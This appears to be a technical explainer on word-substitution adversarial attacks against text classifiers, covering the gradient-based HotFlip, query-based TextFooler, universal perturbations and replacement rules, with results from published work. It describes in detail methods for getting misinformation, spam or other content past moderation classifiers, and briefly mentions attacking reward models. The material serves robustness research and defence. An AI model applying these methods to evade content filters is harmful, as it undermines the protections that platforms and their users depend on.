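# Word substitution in adversarial attacks on text classifiers: fixed and context-dependent replacements

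## What does a word-substitution attack change, and what does it choose?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a film review, spam or not spam for an email, or a topic for a news item. A word-substitution attack replaces a few words of a text so that the classifier assigns the wrong label, although a human reader would still assign the right one. The classifier under attack is called the victim classifier. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software library that collects such attacks, gives a one-word example. A sentiment classifier labelled the phrase "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99 percent confidence. When "spotless" replaced "perfect", the same classifier labelled the phrase negative with 100 percent confidence, after rounding.

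Social media platforms use classifiers to find misleading, harmful or illegal posts, so people who want such posts to stay up have a reason to look for wordings the classifiers miss. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, attacked classifiers on five misinformation-detection tasks, including propaganda and rumour detection, and changed the label for 80 to 100 percent of the texts, depending on the task and the classifier. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, point to two other uses of classifiers, news recommendation and automated sentiment readings that investors trade on. Spam filtering and fraud detection are older uses. The attacks have also spread beyond classifiers. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin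 (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, use word swaps to attack search rankers and reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training.

Attackers can also misspell words or rewrite whole sentences, but *RTD-Guard* (2026) treats word-level changes as the main practical threat. It argues that spell-checkers catch most deliberate typos, and that sentence rewrites succeed less often and stray further from the original meaning. How much these attacks matter in practice is still argued more than measured. In *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, a survey of the field, Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) complain that most papers assume an attacker unlike anyone trying to get past a real spam filter or moderation system.

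### From words to a label

A neural network computes with numbers, so the classifier must first turn words into numbers. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline. The program first cuts long texts and pads short ones to the same length. An embedding layer then looks up a vector for each word, a list of perhaps 300 numbers called the word embedding. The rest of the network computes one score per label from the whole sequence of vectors, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest score.

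A text x is a sequence of words w₁, …, wₙ, in which the same word can appear at several positions. The classifier outputs the label y with the highest score s(x, y), so an attacker only needs to make some other label score higher than the true one. With two labels, the attacker must close the gap between their scores, and Singh and colleagues try to shrink this gap in their attack.

Embeddings are usually trained on large amounts of text, and words used in similar ways end up with nearby vectors. Attackers also use this, treating a word's nearest neighbours as a rough list of synonyms. But antonyms such as "fast" and "slow" appear in similar contexts, so they can be neighbours too. Many attacks therefore use counter-fitted embeddings, which are ordinary embeddings adjusted to move synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. The attacker's embeddings need not be related to the victim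 model's embedding layer.

### Why a swapped word is not a small numerical change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model fail, even though the model handles the original correctly. The idea comes from image recognition, where an attacker can change every pixel by an amount too small to see. Attackers can't make such subtle changes to text, for two reasons given in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018). Readers can see every change, and changing a single word can reverse the meaning of the text. Words are also discrete, so an attacker can't move one hundredth of the way from "good" to "fine".

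Word embeddings are continuous, so an attacker can nudge the vector of "good" by a tiny amount in whatever direction hurts the classifier most. But the nudged vector almost never matches the vector of a real word, so the attacker has to move to an existing word to get a text again. That move can be large, and the new word may make no sense in the sentence. Alzantot and colleagues point out that requiring every replacement to be a near neighbour doesn't help either, because replacing every word in a sentence with its neighbour will often make the sentence ungrammatical.

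Text attacks therefore replace the requirement of invisibility with other requirements. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) require that people still give the altered text its original label, that its meaning stay the same, and that it read as natural, grammatical language. Researchers disagree about whether published attacks meet these requirements.

### What the attacker can see

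A white-box attacker has the victim classifier's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how the classifier's error changes when each input number changes slightly. *destroR* (2025) gives HotFlip, which uses gradients to select word and character swaps, as the standard example.

A black-box attacker can only submit texts and look at what comes back. Each submission is a query. In the setting of Jin and colleagues, the victim returns its label together with a confidence score, and the score makes a great difference to the attacker. If a swap lowers the confidence in the true label from 0.78 to 0.70, the label stays put but the attacker knows that the swap helped. (Terms vary here: Fazla and colleagues call access to scores "grey-box".)

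Some services return only the label, so an attacker cannot tell whether a substitution that fails to flip it has lowered the classifier's confidence. The attacker has to find a misclassified text first and then work back toward the original. The method in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) replaces the words at a random 30 percent of positions with random synonyms until the label flips. It then restores the original words one by one for as long as the label stays wrong, and uses a genetic algorithm to improve the result.

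An attacker without access to the target model can still train a substitute on similar data, attack the substitute with full knowledge of its parameters, and submit the resulting texts to the target. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) tested this kind of transfer across 63 models and found that it often works, though less well against large pre-trained models such as BERT.

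### The four parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues break every attack into a goal, a set of allowed changes, a set of constraints and a search method. TextFooler, an attack by Jin and colleagues, illustrates how these parts work together.

- Its goal is any wrong label. A targeted attack would demand one particular wrong label, which amounts to the same thing when there are only two.
- The allowed change is to replace a word by one of its 50 nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding, provided that the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way) is at least 0.7.
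- The constraints rule out replacements with a different part of speech, changes to function words such as "the" and "when", and any version of the text that a separate sentence-comparison model rates as too far from the original.
- The search deletes each word in turn, records how much the prediction moves, and then works through the words from the most influential down. At each one it takes a candidate that flips the label, if there is one, and otherwise the candidate that most lowers the score of the true label. It repeats this until the label flips or the words run out.

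Many attacks differ in only one or two of these parts. BAE, another standard attack, has the same goal and kind of search as TextFooler, but takes its candidates from a language model instead of an embedding. Other constraints cap the number of changes. For example, Alzantot and colleagues let their attack alter at most 20 percent of the words in a film review.

Three numbers describe how well an attack does. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds a misclassified version. The share of words changed is the number of altered words divided by the length of the text, averaged over texts. The number of queries is how many times the attacker ran the victim model. Many papers report accuracy before and after the attack instead of a success rate. If accuracy falls from A to B, the success rate is (A − B) / A. The table applies this formula to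 TextFooler's results against BERT.

| Texts | Average length (words) | Accuracy before and after | Success rate | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence film reviews | 20 | 86.0% → 11.5% | 87% | 16.7% | 166 |
| News topics | 43 | 94.2% → 12.5% | 87% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Long film reviews | 215 | 90.9% → 13.6% | 85% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Fake-news detection | 885 | 97.8% → 19.3% | 80% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

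The success rates are similar, but the attacks are quite different in scale. The attack changes about three words in a twenty-word review and about a hundred in a news article of average length, where it also needs thousands of queries, which the operator of a real service might well notice. An attack can also succeed more often by changing more words. In their best case, Singh and colleagues cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.8 to 5.8 percent, while BAE cut it only to 27.6 percent, but overall their attack altered almost twice as many words. Looser constraints also raise success rates, and Roth and colleagues warn that these rates are not comparable between attacks with different constraints.

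### Where context enters

Once an attack has chosen which word to replace, the rest of the text can influence the replacement in three ways. The attack may generate candidates from the whole sentence rather than from the word alone. It may try the candidates in the text before picking one. It may also choose the replacement based on the words chosen at other positions.

A film review from the experiments of Alzantot and colleagues is a good test case because it uses the word "terrible" three times. It begins, "This movie had terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors." The classifier under attack labelled it negative with 78.0 percent confidence.

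The simplest attack uses **one fixed replacement per word**. For example, it might replace "terrible" with "horrific" in every review. The attacker can work out the whole table of replacements in advance. *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification* (Gao and Oates, 2019) builds such a table by adding the same vector to every word's embedding and recording which word is then nearest. Yuan and colleagues derive replacement rules from successful attacks. One of their examples turns "President Bush" into "Chairman Bush", which illustrates what can happen when a rule is applied regardless of the neighbouring words. An attack of this kind can still choose which position to change separately for each text, as Gao and Oates do, but the replacement for a given word never varies.

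Some attacks use **a fixed candidate list and a choice made per text**. The word "terrible" always has the same substitutes, perhaps "horrific", "horrifying" and "dreadful". The attack tries each one in a review and keeps the one that most harms the classifier's prediction. In another review, it may choose a different word from the same list. TextFooler works this way, although it also filters out candidates that do not suit the sentence. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) gives the usual formal definition, in which a word's list contains its k nearest neighbours within a set distance in the embedding space.

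An attack can also build **a candidate list for each sentence**. To replace "terrible" in "This movie had terrible acting", it hides the word and uses a masked language model, which is trained to predict missing words, to suggest replacements. The suggestions will be fluent, but they may include "great", which reverses the meaning, so a classifier that then labels the sentence positive is correct. Fazla and colleagues, who get their candidates from such a model, note that it is likely to produce some antonyms. These lists also take more work to make than fixed ones, because the attacker needs new ones for each text.

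The remaining option is to keep **several replacements open at each position** and judge them together. TextFooler fixes its choice for one word before moving to the next and does not return to it. But a replacement that looks second-best alone may be the better one once a neighbouring word has changed. With four candidates for each "terrible", plus the option of leaving it alone, the opening sentence already has 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 versions. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, note that this number grows exponentially with the number of words the attacker may change: ten positions with eight substitutes each give 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. No attacker can query them all, so these methods keep a limited set of promising versions and improve on them. They work with either kind of list. Fazla and colleagues combine the search with a language model's suggestions, while Alzantot and colleagues start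 from the eight nearest neighbours of each word and use a language model to keep the four that best fit the sentence.

In the review, the attack of Alzantot and colleagues produced "horrific" acting, "horrific" plot and "horrifying" choice of actors, so one word received two different replacements within a single sentence. The attack also replaced "considered" with "regarded" and "kids" with "youngsters". These five changes, in a text of about forty words, switched the victim's label to positive, at 59.8 percent confidence. The example doesn't show whether two different replacements were necessary, since "horrific" in all three places might have worked just as well.

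## How does a gradient choose a replacement word?

An attacker with white-box access can rank every possible replacement for a word without running the victim classifier on any altered text. The ranking uses the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The loss rises as the classifier gives the true label a lower probability, so the attacker looks for swaps that raise it.

### The first-order estimate

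Suppose the word w stands at some position in a text, and write e(w) for its embedding. The gradient of the loss at that position is a vector g with as many entries as e(w). Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises when the matching entry of the embedding rises and everything else in the text stays as it is. If the embedding moves by a small displacement d, calculus gives

L(e(w) + d) − L(e(w)) ≈ d · g,

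where the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Replacing w by another word v moves the embedding by d = e(v) − e(w), so the predicted change in the loss is

(e(v) − e(w)) · g.

This is the first-order estimate, "first-order" because it uses the slope of the loss and leaves out its curvature.

One forward and one backward pass through the classifier give g for all positions. Scoring each candidate then takes only a dot product. Testing every single-word swap by running the classifier would take about 400,000 runs for a text of forty words and a vocabulary of 10,000. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) used the estimate to attack translation systems in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*. They note that scoring the whole vocabulary at every position takes no more computation than the step in which such a system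 scores its possible output words.

The vectors in the formula must come from the victim model, because g measures the response to changes in those vectors. The candidate list can still come from a thesaurus or another embedding. At a given position, e(w) · g is the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends only on e(v) · g. The original word's vector, e(w), matters when the attacker compares swaps at different positions.

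In a small example with two-entry embeddings, the word w has the embedding e(w) = (1, 0), and the candidates are a = (0, 1), b = (0.5, 0) and c = (2, 1). In one text, the gradient at w's position is (−2, 1). Moving from w to a is a displacement of (−1, 1), so the estimate for a is (−1)(−2) + (1)(1) = 3. In another text that contains w, the gradient is (2, −1).

| Candidate | Displacement from w | Estimate when g = (−2, 1) | Estimate when g = (2, −1) |
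|---|---|---|---|
| a | (−1, 1) | **3** | −3 |
| b | (−0.5, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| c | (1, 1) | −1 | **1** |

The attack picks a in one text and c in the other, although the word, its embedding and the candidate list are the same. Only the gradient differs, because the network computes it from the whole text. An ordinary gradient attack therefore chooses a replacement for each position it changes rather than a fixed replacement for the word. The choice can vary even within one text, since the three occurrences of "terrible" in the film review share an embedding but generally have different gradients. To get the same displacement everywhere, an attacker has to impose it, as Gao and Oates do by adding one vector to every word.

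The gradient reflects context only in that it depends on how the surrounding words affect the classifier's response. It contains no information about whether the new word is grammatical there or keeps the meaning.

### From a gradient to a word

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, attacked a film-review classifier built on an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and keeps a memory of what it has read. Their algorithm uses only the signs of the gradient. For a chosen word, it searches a dictionary of 10,000 words for the one whose displacement has signs closest to the gradient's. (They differentiate the score of the current label, which the attacker wants to lower, so their signs are the reverse of those for the loss.) In the example above, the gradient (−2, 1) has signs (−, +), and *a* matches them exactly.

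Signs alone can mislead when the gradient's entries differ in size. With a gradient of (5, 0.1, 0.1), a displacement of (−1, 1, 1) matches two of the three signs, but its first-order estimate is −4.8. The opposite displacement, (1, −1, −1), matches only one sign, and its estimate is +4.8. Choosing by signs would therefore select the first swap, which should lower the loss. However, Michel and colleagues report that their attacks worked better when they replaced the gradient by its signs but kept the full displacement, so the size of the gradient's entries is not always a useful guide.

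Papernot and colleagues made the classifier mislabel all of its roughly 2,000 training reviews by changing an average of 9.18 words in reviews of about 71 words. They did not restrict the replacements, and one altered review reads "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", where "Excellent" replaced "I". Their 100 percent success rate therefore measures how easily arbitrary replacements make this classifier mislabel its own training reviews.

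A different approach is to move the embedding along the gradient and then look for a real word nearby. Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, describe a family of attacks that work this way. With a step size ε, the attacker moves to the point e(w) + εg and takes the word whose vector lies closest to it. The squared distance from that point to a candidate is

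|d − εg|² = |d|² − 2ε d · g + ε²|g|².

The last term is the same for every candidate, so the nearest word is the one with the largest value of

d · g − |d|² / (2ε).

That is the first-order estimate minus a penalty for distance from w, and the step size determines how large the penalty is. In the example with g = (−2, 1), w is still the nearest word after a step of 0.1, so the text does not change. A step of 0.25 replaces w with b, and a step of 1 replaces it with a.

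Finding a step that reaches a useful word is hard in practice. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) addresses this by allowing only perturbations that point towards neighbouring words. In one of its examples, changing "this" to "that" turned a negative prediction positive. Its comparison found that earlier, unrestricted perturbations hardly ever led back to an effective text. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization* (2018) similarly describes attacks through the embedding layer in general as efficient but with a low success rate.

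An attacker without gradients can imitate the nearest-word method by querying the classifier. The algorithm in *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) tries a few neighbouring words and weights the direction to each by how much that substitution changed the classifier's loss per unit of distance. It then moves the original word's embedding along the sum of these weighted directions and picks the word nearest to the new point.

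Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, skip the intermediate point and choose the swap with the largest estimate. They designed the method for character-level classifiers, which receive each character as a one-hot vector, a row of zeros with a single 1 in that character's place. Flipping character a to b moves the 1 from a's place to b's, so the predicted change is the derivative for b minus the derivative for a. In a word-level classifier, the derivative for word v's place equals e(v) · g, so the predicted change from replacing w with v is again (e(v) − e(w)) · g. To choose a single swap, the method takes the largest of these values over all positions and words.

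Without further limits, that maximum can fall on any word. In one French sentence that Michel and colleagues attacked, the search replaced "Pourquoi" ("why") in "Why do this?" with "construisant" ("building"). For their word-level test on film reviews, Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore required the two words to have a cosine similarity of more than 0.8 and the same part of speech, and they excluded function words and other forms of the same word. With one or two swaps, they found only 41 adversarial examples, or 2 percent of the correctly classified reviews. In one of these, an otherwise damning review calls the film's name "terrific" instead of "good". The number of examples is low more because of the constraints than because of the gradient, since the constraints left so few candidates for the estimate to rank.

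*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses the same formula outside classification, to look for word swaps that make a large model's written reasoning less useful for training a copy of the model.

The Fast Gradient Projection Method, an attack from *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021), applies the estimate to a synonym list.

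1. For each word of the original text, it lists all words within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 in a counter-fitted embedding space.
2. It computes the gradient and finds the synonym with the largest estimate at each position.
3. It compares these winners across positions and makes the one swap with the largest estimate of all.
4. If the label has not changed, it computes a new gradient for the altered text and repeats the last two steps.

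The attack succeeds only if it changes fewer than a quarter of the words. It can revisit a position, but it always chooses from the synonyms of the original word, so repeated changes cannot drift away from that word. The name comes from geometry, where d · g is the length of the gradient multiplied by the length of the displacement's projection onto the gradient's direction.

### Where the estimate goes wrong

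The estimate becomes exact only as the displacement d approaches zero, and swapping one word for another is never a tiny displacement. The next term in the expansion of the loss is ½ dᵀHd, where the Hessian matrix H holds the rates at which the gradient changes as the embedding moves. Doubling the length of d without changing its direction doubles the estimate and quadruples this correction.

In the example with g = (−2, 1), if each entry of the gradient falls by 4 for every unit that the matching entry of the embedding rises, the correction is −2|d|². Candidate a has an estimate of 3 and |d|² = 2, so the real change in the loss is 3 − 4 = −1, and the swap makes the classifier more confident in the true label. Candidate b has an estimate of 1 and |d|² = 0.25, so the loss rises by 0.5. The nearest-word method with a step of 0.25 would have picked b, because the method's penalty happens to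 equal the correction missing from the estimate. However, an attacker normally does not know the curvature, which can differ between words and between texts.

Maximising the estimate over the whole vocabulary makes this problem worse. For displacements in the same direction, d · g grows with the length of the jump, so the search tends to pick long jumps, where the estimate is least reliable. Michel and colleagues tried limiting each word's replacements to its ten nearest neighbours, partly to keep the meaning and partly because the first-order assumption is more likely to hold over short distances. The limit also weakened the attack. Against a word-based LSTM that translated French into English, one unrestricted swap lowered the average translation quality score by about 26 percent, compared with about 15 percent for one swap from the neighbour list.

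Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) argue in *S-GBT* that models whose gradients vary sharply can still fail after a defence has limited their first-order sensitivity. To account for this curvature, they bound the effect of a word substitution by a linear term plus a quadratic one.

Making several swaps from one gradient introduces another error. Each estimate assumes that the rest of the text stays the same, but every swap changes the text around the others. For swaps at two positions with displacements d₁ and d₂, adding the two estimates leaves out the term d₁ᵀH₁₂d₂, where H₁₂ describes how moving one embedding changes the gradient at the other position. This term could be large with negation, for example, because the effect of "good" on a sentiment score depends on whether "not" stands before it. In the numerical example, if a swap elsewhere changed the gradient at w's position from (−2, 1)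 to (2, −1), the estimate for candidate a would fall from 3 to −3, and if the attack had already chosen a, the two swaps would partly cancel each other.

The published algorithm of Papernot and colleagues computes every gradient at the original review, so it is open to this error. HotFlip recomputes the gradient after each change. It predicts the effect of three successive changes by adding the estimates for the first in the original text, the second in the text with one change, and the third in the text with two. Ebrahimi and colleagues combine this with beam search, which keeps the most promising partly altered texts at each step (ten in their experiments) and extends all of them. Keeping b texts over r steps takes only on the order of b × r forward and backward passes.

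To generate altered texts quickly enough for training a more robust character-level classifier, the same researchers applied all the top-ranked flips from a single gradient at once. The beam-search attack still fooled the classifier trained on these texts 69 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the ordinary classifier. The researchers attribute the remaining weakness mainly to the difference between the two attacks, since beam search is strictly stronger than the faster method.

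Recomputing the gradient adds up to a lot of computation when there are many texts to attack. *White-to-Black* (2019) points out that HotFlip reuses nothing from one text when it attacks the next, so it has to run the full search every time.

Recomputing the gradient accounts for earlier swaps, but it doesn't correct the error in the estimate for the next swap when the replacement is far from the original word in embedding space. To correct that error, the attacker has to run the classifier on the changed text. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) uses the gradient only to decide which words to attack first. For each of those words, the attack tries four kinds of misspelling and a near neighbour in embedding space, runs the classifier on each version, and keeps the one that most lowers confidence in the true label. Many attacks could instead use the gradient estimate to shortlist replacements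 and run the classifier only on those.

### How well gradient-chosen swaps perform

In 2020, Wang and colleagues compared their method with three query-based attacks and with the sign-matching method of Papernot and colleagues, restricted to synonyms. GSA, a greedy search, picks the synonym that most lowers the classifier's confidence. PWWS combines that drop in confidence with a measure of how important the word is to the prediction. IGA, a genetic algorithm, keeps a population of altered texts and recombines the best ones. The table gives the results for an LSTM on 200 texts from each of three collections: news articles with four topics, encyclopedia entries with 14 categories, and questions from Yahoo! Answers with ten topics.

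| Attack | Accuracy, news | Accuracy, encyclopedia | Accuracy, questions | Time for 200 news texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 99.0% | 72.5% | – |
| Sign matching, synonyms only | 61.5% | 77.0% | 43.0% | 1,676 s |
| GSA | 35.0% | 49.0% | 19.5% | 643 s |
| PWWS | 30.0% | 52.5% | 12.5% | 28,203 s |
| IGA | 26.5% | 38.5% | 5.5% | 47,142 s |
| Fast Gradient Projection | 31.0% | 45.5% | 17.0% | 29 s |

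The gradient method took half a minute and the genetic algorithm (IGA) took thirteen hours, but the gradient method left the classifier 4.5 points more accurate on news. Across all three collections and three types of network, the gradient method was on average nearly 20 times faster than GSA and about 970 times faster than IGA. IGA lowered accuracy the most in all nine cases, by 2.5 to 11.5 points more than the gradient method. The 2.5-point difference is five texts out of 200.

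The gradient method's speed advantage depends a good deal on the classifier under attack. Against a convolutional network, which processes a text in parallel, PWWS took 122 seconds on the news texts and the gradient method took 8, making it about 15 times faster. Against the LSTM, it was over 900 times faster. The gradient method also had full access to the classifier's parameters, while the query-based methods need only its scores. The experiments did not include a large pre-trained model such as BERT.

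The gradient method did more damage than GSA in all nine cases, even though it only estimates the drop in confidence that GSA measures directly. The most likely explanation is that the two attacks also search differently, so their results don't isolate the quality of the estimate. The gradient method also did much more damage than sign matching, but this doesn't prove that using the full sizes of the entries helps, because those two methods also differ in how they choose positions and when they compute the gradient.

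*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly what the gradient contributes, although it attacks language models (four sizes of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5) rather than classifiers. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and its loss measures how bad its predictions are. The attack picked positions at random. At each one, it used the first-order estimate to shortlist 50 tokens, ran the model with each of them, and kept the token that raised the loss most, if any did. As a control, the researchers put random tokens at the same positions.

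With up to 30 percent of tokens changed, the attack raised the loss of the smallest GPT-2 from 3.92 to 11.03, while the random control raised it to 8.52. The attack also raised the loss more than the control did on the other five models, and at a rate of 5 percent. Both changed tokens at the same positions, so the difference comes from the choice of replacement.

Much of that difference seems to depend on actually running the model on the shortlisted tokens. When Chan and colleagues cut the shortlist to a single token, so that the estimate alone chose the replacement, the loss of the smallest GPT-2 reached only 8.91, not far above the random control. With 100 tokens on the shortlist it reached 11.65, though each extra token beyond 50 added very little. The comparison with the control is rough because the attack keeps the original token when no candidate raises the loss, which happens more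 often with one candidate than with fifty. Still, the result fits the mathematics, since this attack could choose any token in the vocabulary, however distant its vector, whereas the synonym lists of Wang and colleagues exclude distant words before the estimate ranks anything.

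## Which attacks give a word the same replacement in every text, and how well do they work?

An attacker who has a table of fixed replacements can alter a new text with little more than word lookups. This requires no gradients and, with some tables, no queries to the victim classifier.

### One vector for every word

Gao and Oates train the single vector δ that they add to every word's embedding so that it raises the classifier's loss. If Lᵢ(δ) is the loss on text i after this shift, they maximise the average

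(1/N) Σ Lᵢ(δ), with |δ| ≤ ε,

over N training texts, where ε limits the vector's length. The search starts from δ = 0. For each small batch of texts, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to δ and takes a step, then shortens δ to length ε if it has grown too long.

Because δ is added at every position, the gradient of the loss with respect to δ is the sum of the gradients at each position. At the start of the search, the first-order estimate of the average rise in loss is therefore δ · G, where G is that sum averaged over the texts. Small shifts add up over a text. If δ has length 0.2 and the gradient at each position has a component of 0.5 in the direction of δ, each position adds 0.1 to the estimated rise, so the estimate for a twenty-word text is 2.

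Gao and Oates tested the vector on BERT. With a vector of length 0.2, accuracy on film-review sentences fell from 92.9 to 58.5 percent. On the task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, it fell from 91.8 to 49.9 percent, about the same as guessing. Random vectors of the same length hardly changed either figure. The search also needs little data. With a vector of length 0.15 computed from a tenth of the film-review training texts, accuracy fell to 66.3 percent, compared with 66.2 percent when they used nine tenths.

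Another version of the attack uses a separate trained vector for each word, again the same in every text. In principle it is at least as strong as the version with a single shared vector, because the separate vectors could all equal the shared one. But it did less damage, leaving accuracy at 60.8 percent on film reviews and 90.8 percent on the question task. This is probably because a rare word's own vector has few training examples, whereas every word in every text contributes to training the shared vector.

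These accuracies are for shifted vectors, not real texts. The vector δ defines a table of replacements in which each word w becomes the word nearest to e(w) + δ. Neither e(w) nor δ depends on the text, so w has the same replacement in every text.

If the vector is short, most words in that table stay as they are. For another word v, let d = e(v) − e(w). The shifted point is nearer to v than to w only if |d − δ|² < |δ|², which simplifies to

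d · δ > |d|² / 2.

To replace w with v, the vector δ has to reach more than halfway from w to v, measured along the line between them, so a word with no neighbour within a distance of 2|δ| is not replaced. In the earlier two-entry example, the nearest neighbour of w = (1, 0) is b = (0.5, 0), at a distance of 0.5. No vector shorter than 0.25 changes w, while δ = (−0.3, 0) turns it into b in every text. By the first-order estimate, that swap raises the loss in one of the example's two texts and lowers it in the other.

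Gao and Oates kept their vectors much shorter than the average embedding. Even at length 0.2, a word kept on average about 84 to 88 percent of its five nearest neighbours, depending on the task. To produce texts, they swapped one word in each, choosing the word furthest from its replacement. They give five examples from a task in which BERT judges whether a sentence is grammatical, but they don't report a success rate.

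In one example "the" becomes "a", and in another "a" becomes "the". A single shift can't cause both changes, because a vector that moves "the" towards "a" moves "a" away from "the". The method must therefore forbid keeping the original word. It then picks the other word with the smallest value of |d|² − 2d · δ, where d is the vector from the original word to the candidate and δ is the vector that Gao and Oates trained. When δ is short, the first term dominates, so most entries in the table are probably the original word's nearest neighbour, with little influence from δ.

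It is also doubtful that the examples show BERT making errors. BERT correctly labelled "a bears sniffed" ungrammatical, and Gao and Oates concede that their altered sentences are unlikely to be acceptable English. Replacing "and" with a comma changed BERT's label from acceptable to unacceptable for one sentence and from unacceptable to acceptable for another. The experiment shows that BERT is very sensitive to a small shift applied to all its inputs at once, but it doesn't show that the resulting table of words makes a good attack.

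### Scores for single words

A simpler way to build a table is to run the victim classifier on one word at a time. In *To Transfer or Not to Transfer*, Pal and Tople (2020) score each word using the probabilities the classifier assigns to it. With two labels, a word's score for the more probable label is the difference between the two probabilities, and its score for the other label is zero. For example, a word that a fake-news detector rates 90 percent fake and 10 percent real has a fake score of 0.8 and a real score of 0. With more labels, the method subtracts the average probability of the other labels.

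Adding up the scores of all the words in a text gives a crude prediction of its label. For one fake-news detector, this sum, adjusted for how many words in the vocabulary favor each label, gave the correct label for 97.4 percent of 4,000 articles. At least 3,000 of those articles must have come from the detector's training data, since the test set had only 1,000, so the figure probably overstates the method's accuracy. Still, the result suggests that the detector relied heavily on which words were present and much less on how they combined.

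The attack goes through the words of a text in order of their score for the current label, starting with the highest. For each word, it takes the 10 or 20 nearest neighbours in GloVe, a public set of word embeddings, and keeps those with the same part of speech. It then picks the one with the highest score for the label the attacker wants. It stops after changing a set share of the words, usually 20 percent. The replacement depends on the word, its part of speech and the desired label, but on nothing else in the sentence.

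Scoring a vocabulary of about 43,000 words would take about as many queries. Pal and Tople instead queried the 1,000 most common words and trained a small model to predict the scores of the rest from their GloVe vectors. This gave the attack exact scores for most of the words likely to appear in a text. It then needed no further queries, however many texts it altered.

The attack targeted LSTMs initialized with GloVe embeddings. With 20 neighbours per word, it made the sentiment classifier label 94.2 percent of positive film reviews as negative and 95.9 percent of negative ones as positive. It made the fake news detector label 89.3 percent of real articles as fake, but only 70.5 percent of fake ones as real. Pal and Tople attribute this gap to the detector associating more words with fake news than with real news, which gives the attack more words to choose from when making real articles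 look fake.

Having suitable neighbours matters even more when there are several labels. On newsgroup posts with six topics, the attack could change the classifier's label to "recreation" for every political post it tried, but to "computer" for only 3 percent, even when it could choose from 300 neighbours per word. Political words have few neighbours that the classifier associates with computers. With 300 neighbours per word, many replacements are also unlikely to be synonyms.

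Pal and Tople also attacked the film review that uses "terrible" three times. Their version has "unspeakable directing, unspeakable assassination, and unspeakable choice of characters". Their classifier labelled the original negative with 99 percent confidence and the altered review positive with 90 percent. The attack succeeded with one replacement for all three occurrences of "terrible", although it also changed "acting", "plot", "actors" and "slightly". It replaced "plot" with "assassination", which fits a plot to kill someone but not the plot of a film, because a table indexed only by word and part of speech can't distinguish the two senses.

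Pal and Tople report that BERT resisted this attack, which they attribute to the model's use of the whole sentence. They give no success rate against BERT.

### Rules from successful attacks

Attackers can also collect replacements that have already worked. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP models*, start from changes that keep a text's meaning but alter the model's prediction. Yuan and colleagues explain that these changes come from back-translation, which paraphrases a sentence by translating it into another language and back. Ribeiro and colleagues then generalise these changes into simple replacement rules, called semantically equivalent adversarial rules, that cause errors in many texts.

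Ribeiro and colleagues intended the rules mainly for debugging. They report that, in user studies, the rules caused four times as many mistakes as the bugs that human experts found, and that retraining on altered texts significantly reduced the bugs without lowering accuracy. The comparison with experts shows that the rules are useful for finding faults, but it does not measure the attack success rate.

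In *Model Robustness with Text Classification*, Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2020) extracted rules from successful attacks on a convolutional network and applied them to two other classifiers. Their rules include a little context, such as "replace 'good' by 'fantastic' before a noun". In one negative review of a radio, changing "good reception" to "fantastic reception" lowered the probability of a negative label from 0.56 to 0.33. Another rule replaces "small" with "tiny", and another replaces "first" with "second", which plainly changes the meaning.

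On Amazon reviews of electronics, the effect was modest.

| Words changed per review | Convolutional network (source of the rules) | LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.1% | 89.1% | 93.0% |
| 1 | 87.4% | 86.1% | 92.0% |
| 2 | 85.9% | 85.2% | 90.4% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 84.9% | 88.4% |

One change barely affected DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, but three changes reduced its accuracy slightly more than they reduced that of the other two networks. Singh, Joshi and colleagues suggest that a transformer (the type of network behind BERT) resists a single swap because it builds each word's representation from the surrounding words as well. The accuracy figures also depend on how many reviews contain a phrase the rules match, since the rules leave all other reviews unchanged.

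### Rules from averages over a training set

A rule collected from a successful attack may have failed in every other text. Yuan and colleagues count the failures too. Their algorithm goes through every word w in every training text x, tries each allowed replacement v, and measures how the label scores change. If y is the true label and x′ is the text with v in place of w, one trial contributes

[s(x, y) − s(x′, y)] + Σ [s(x′, z) − s(x, z)],

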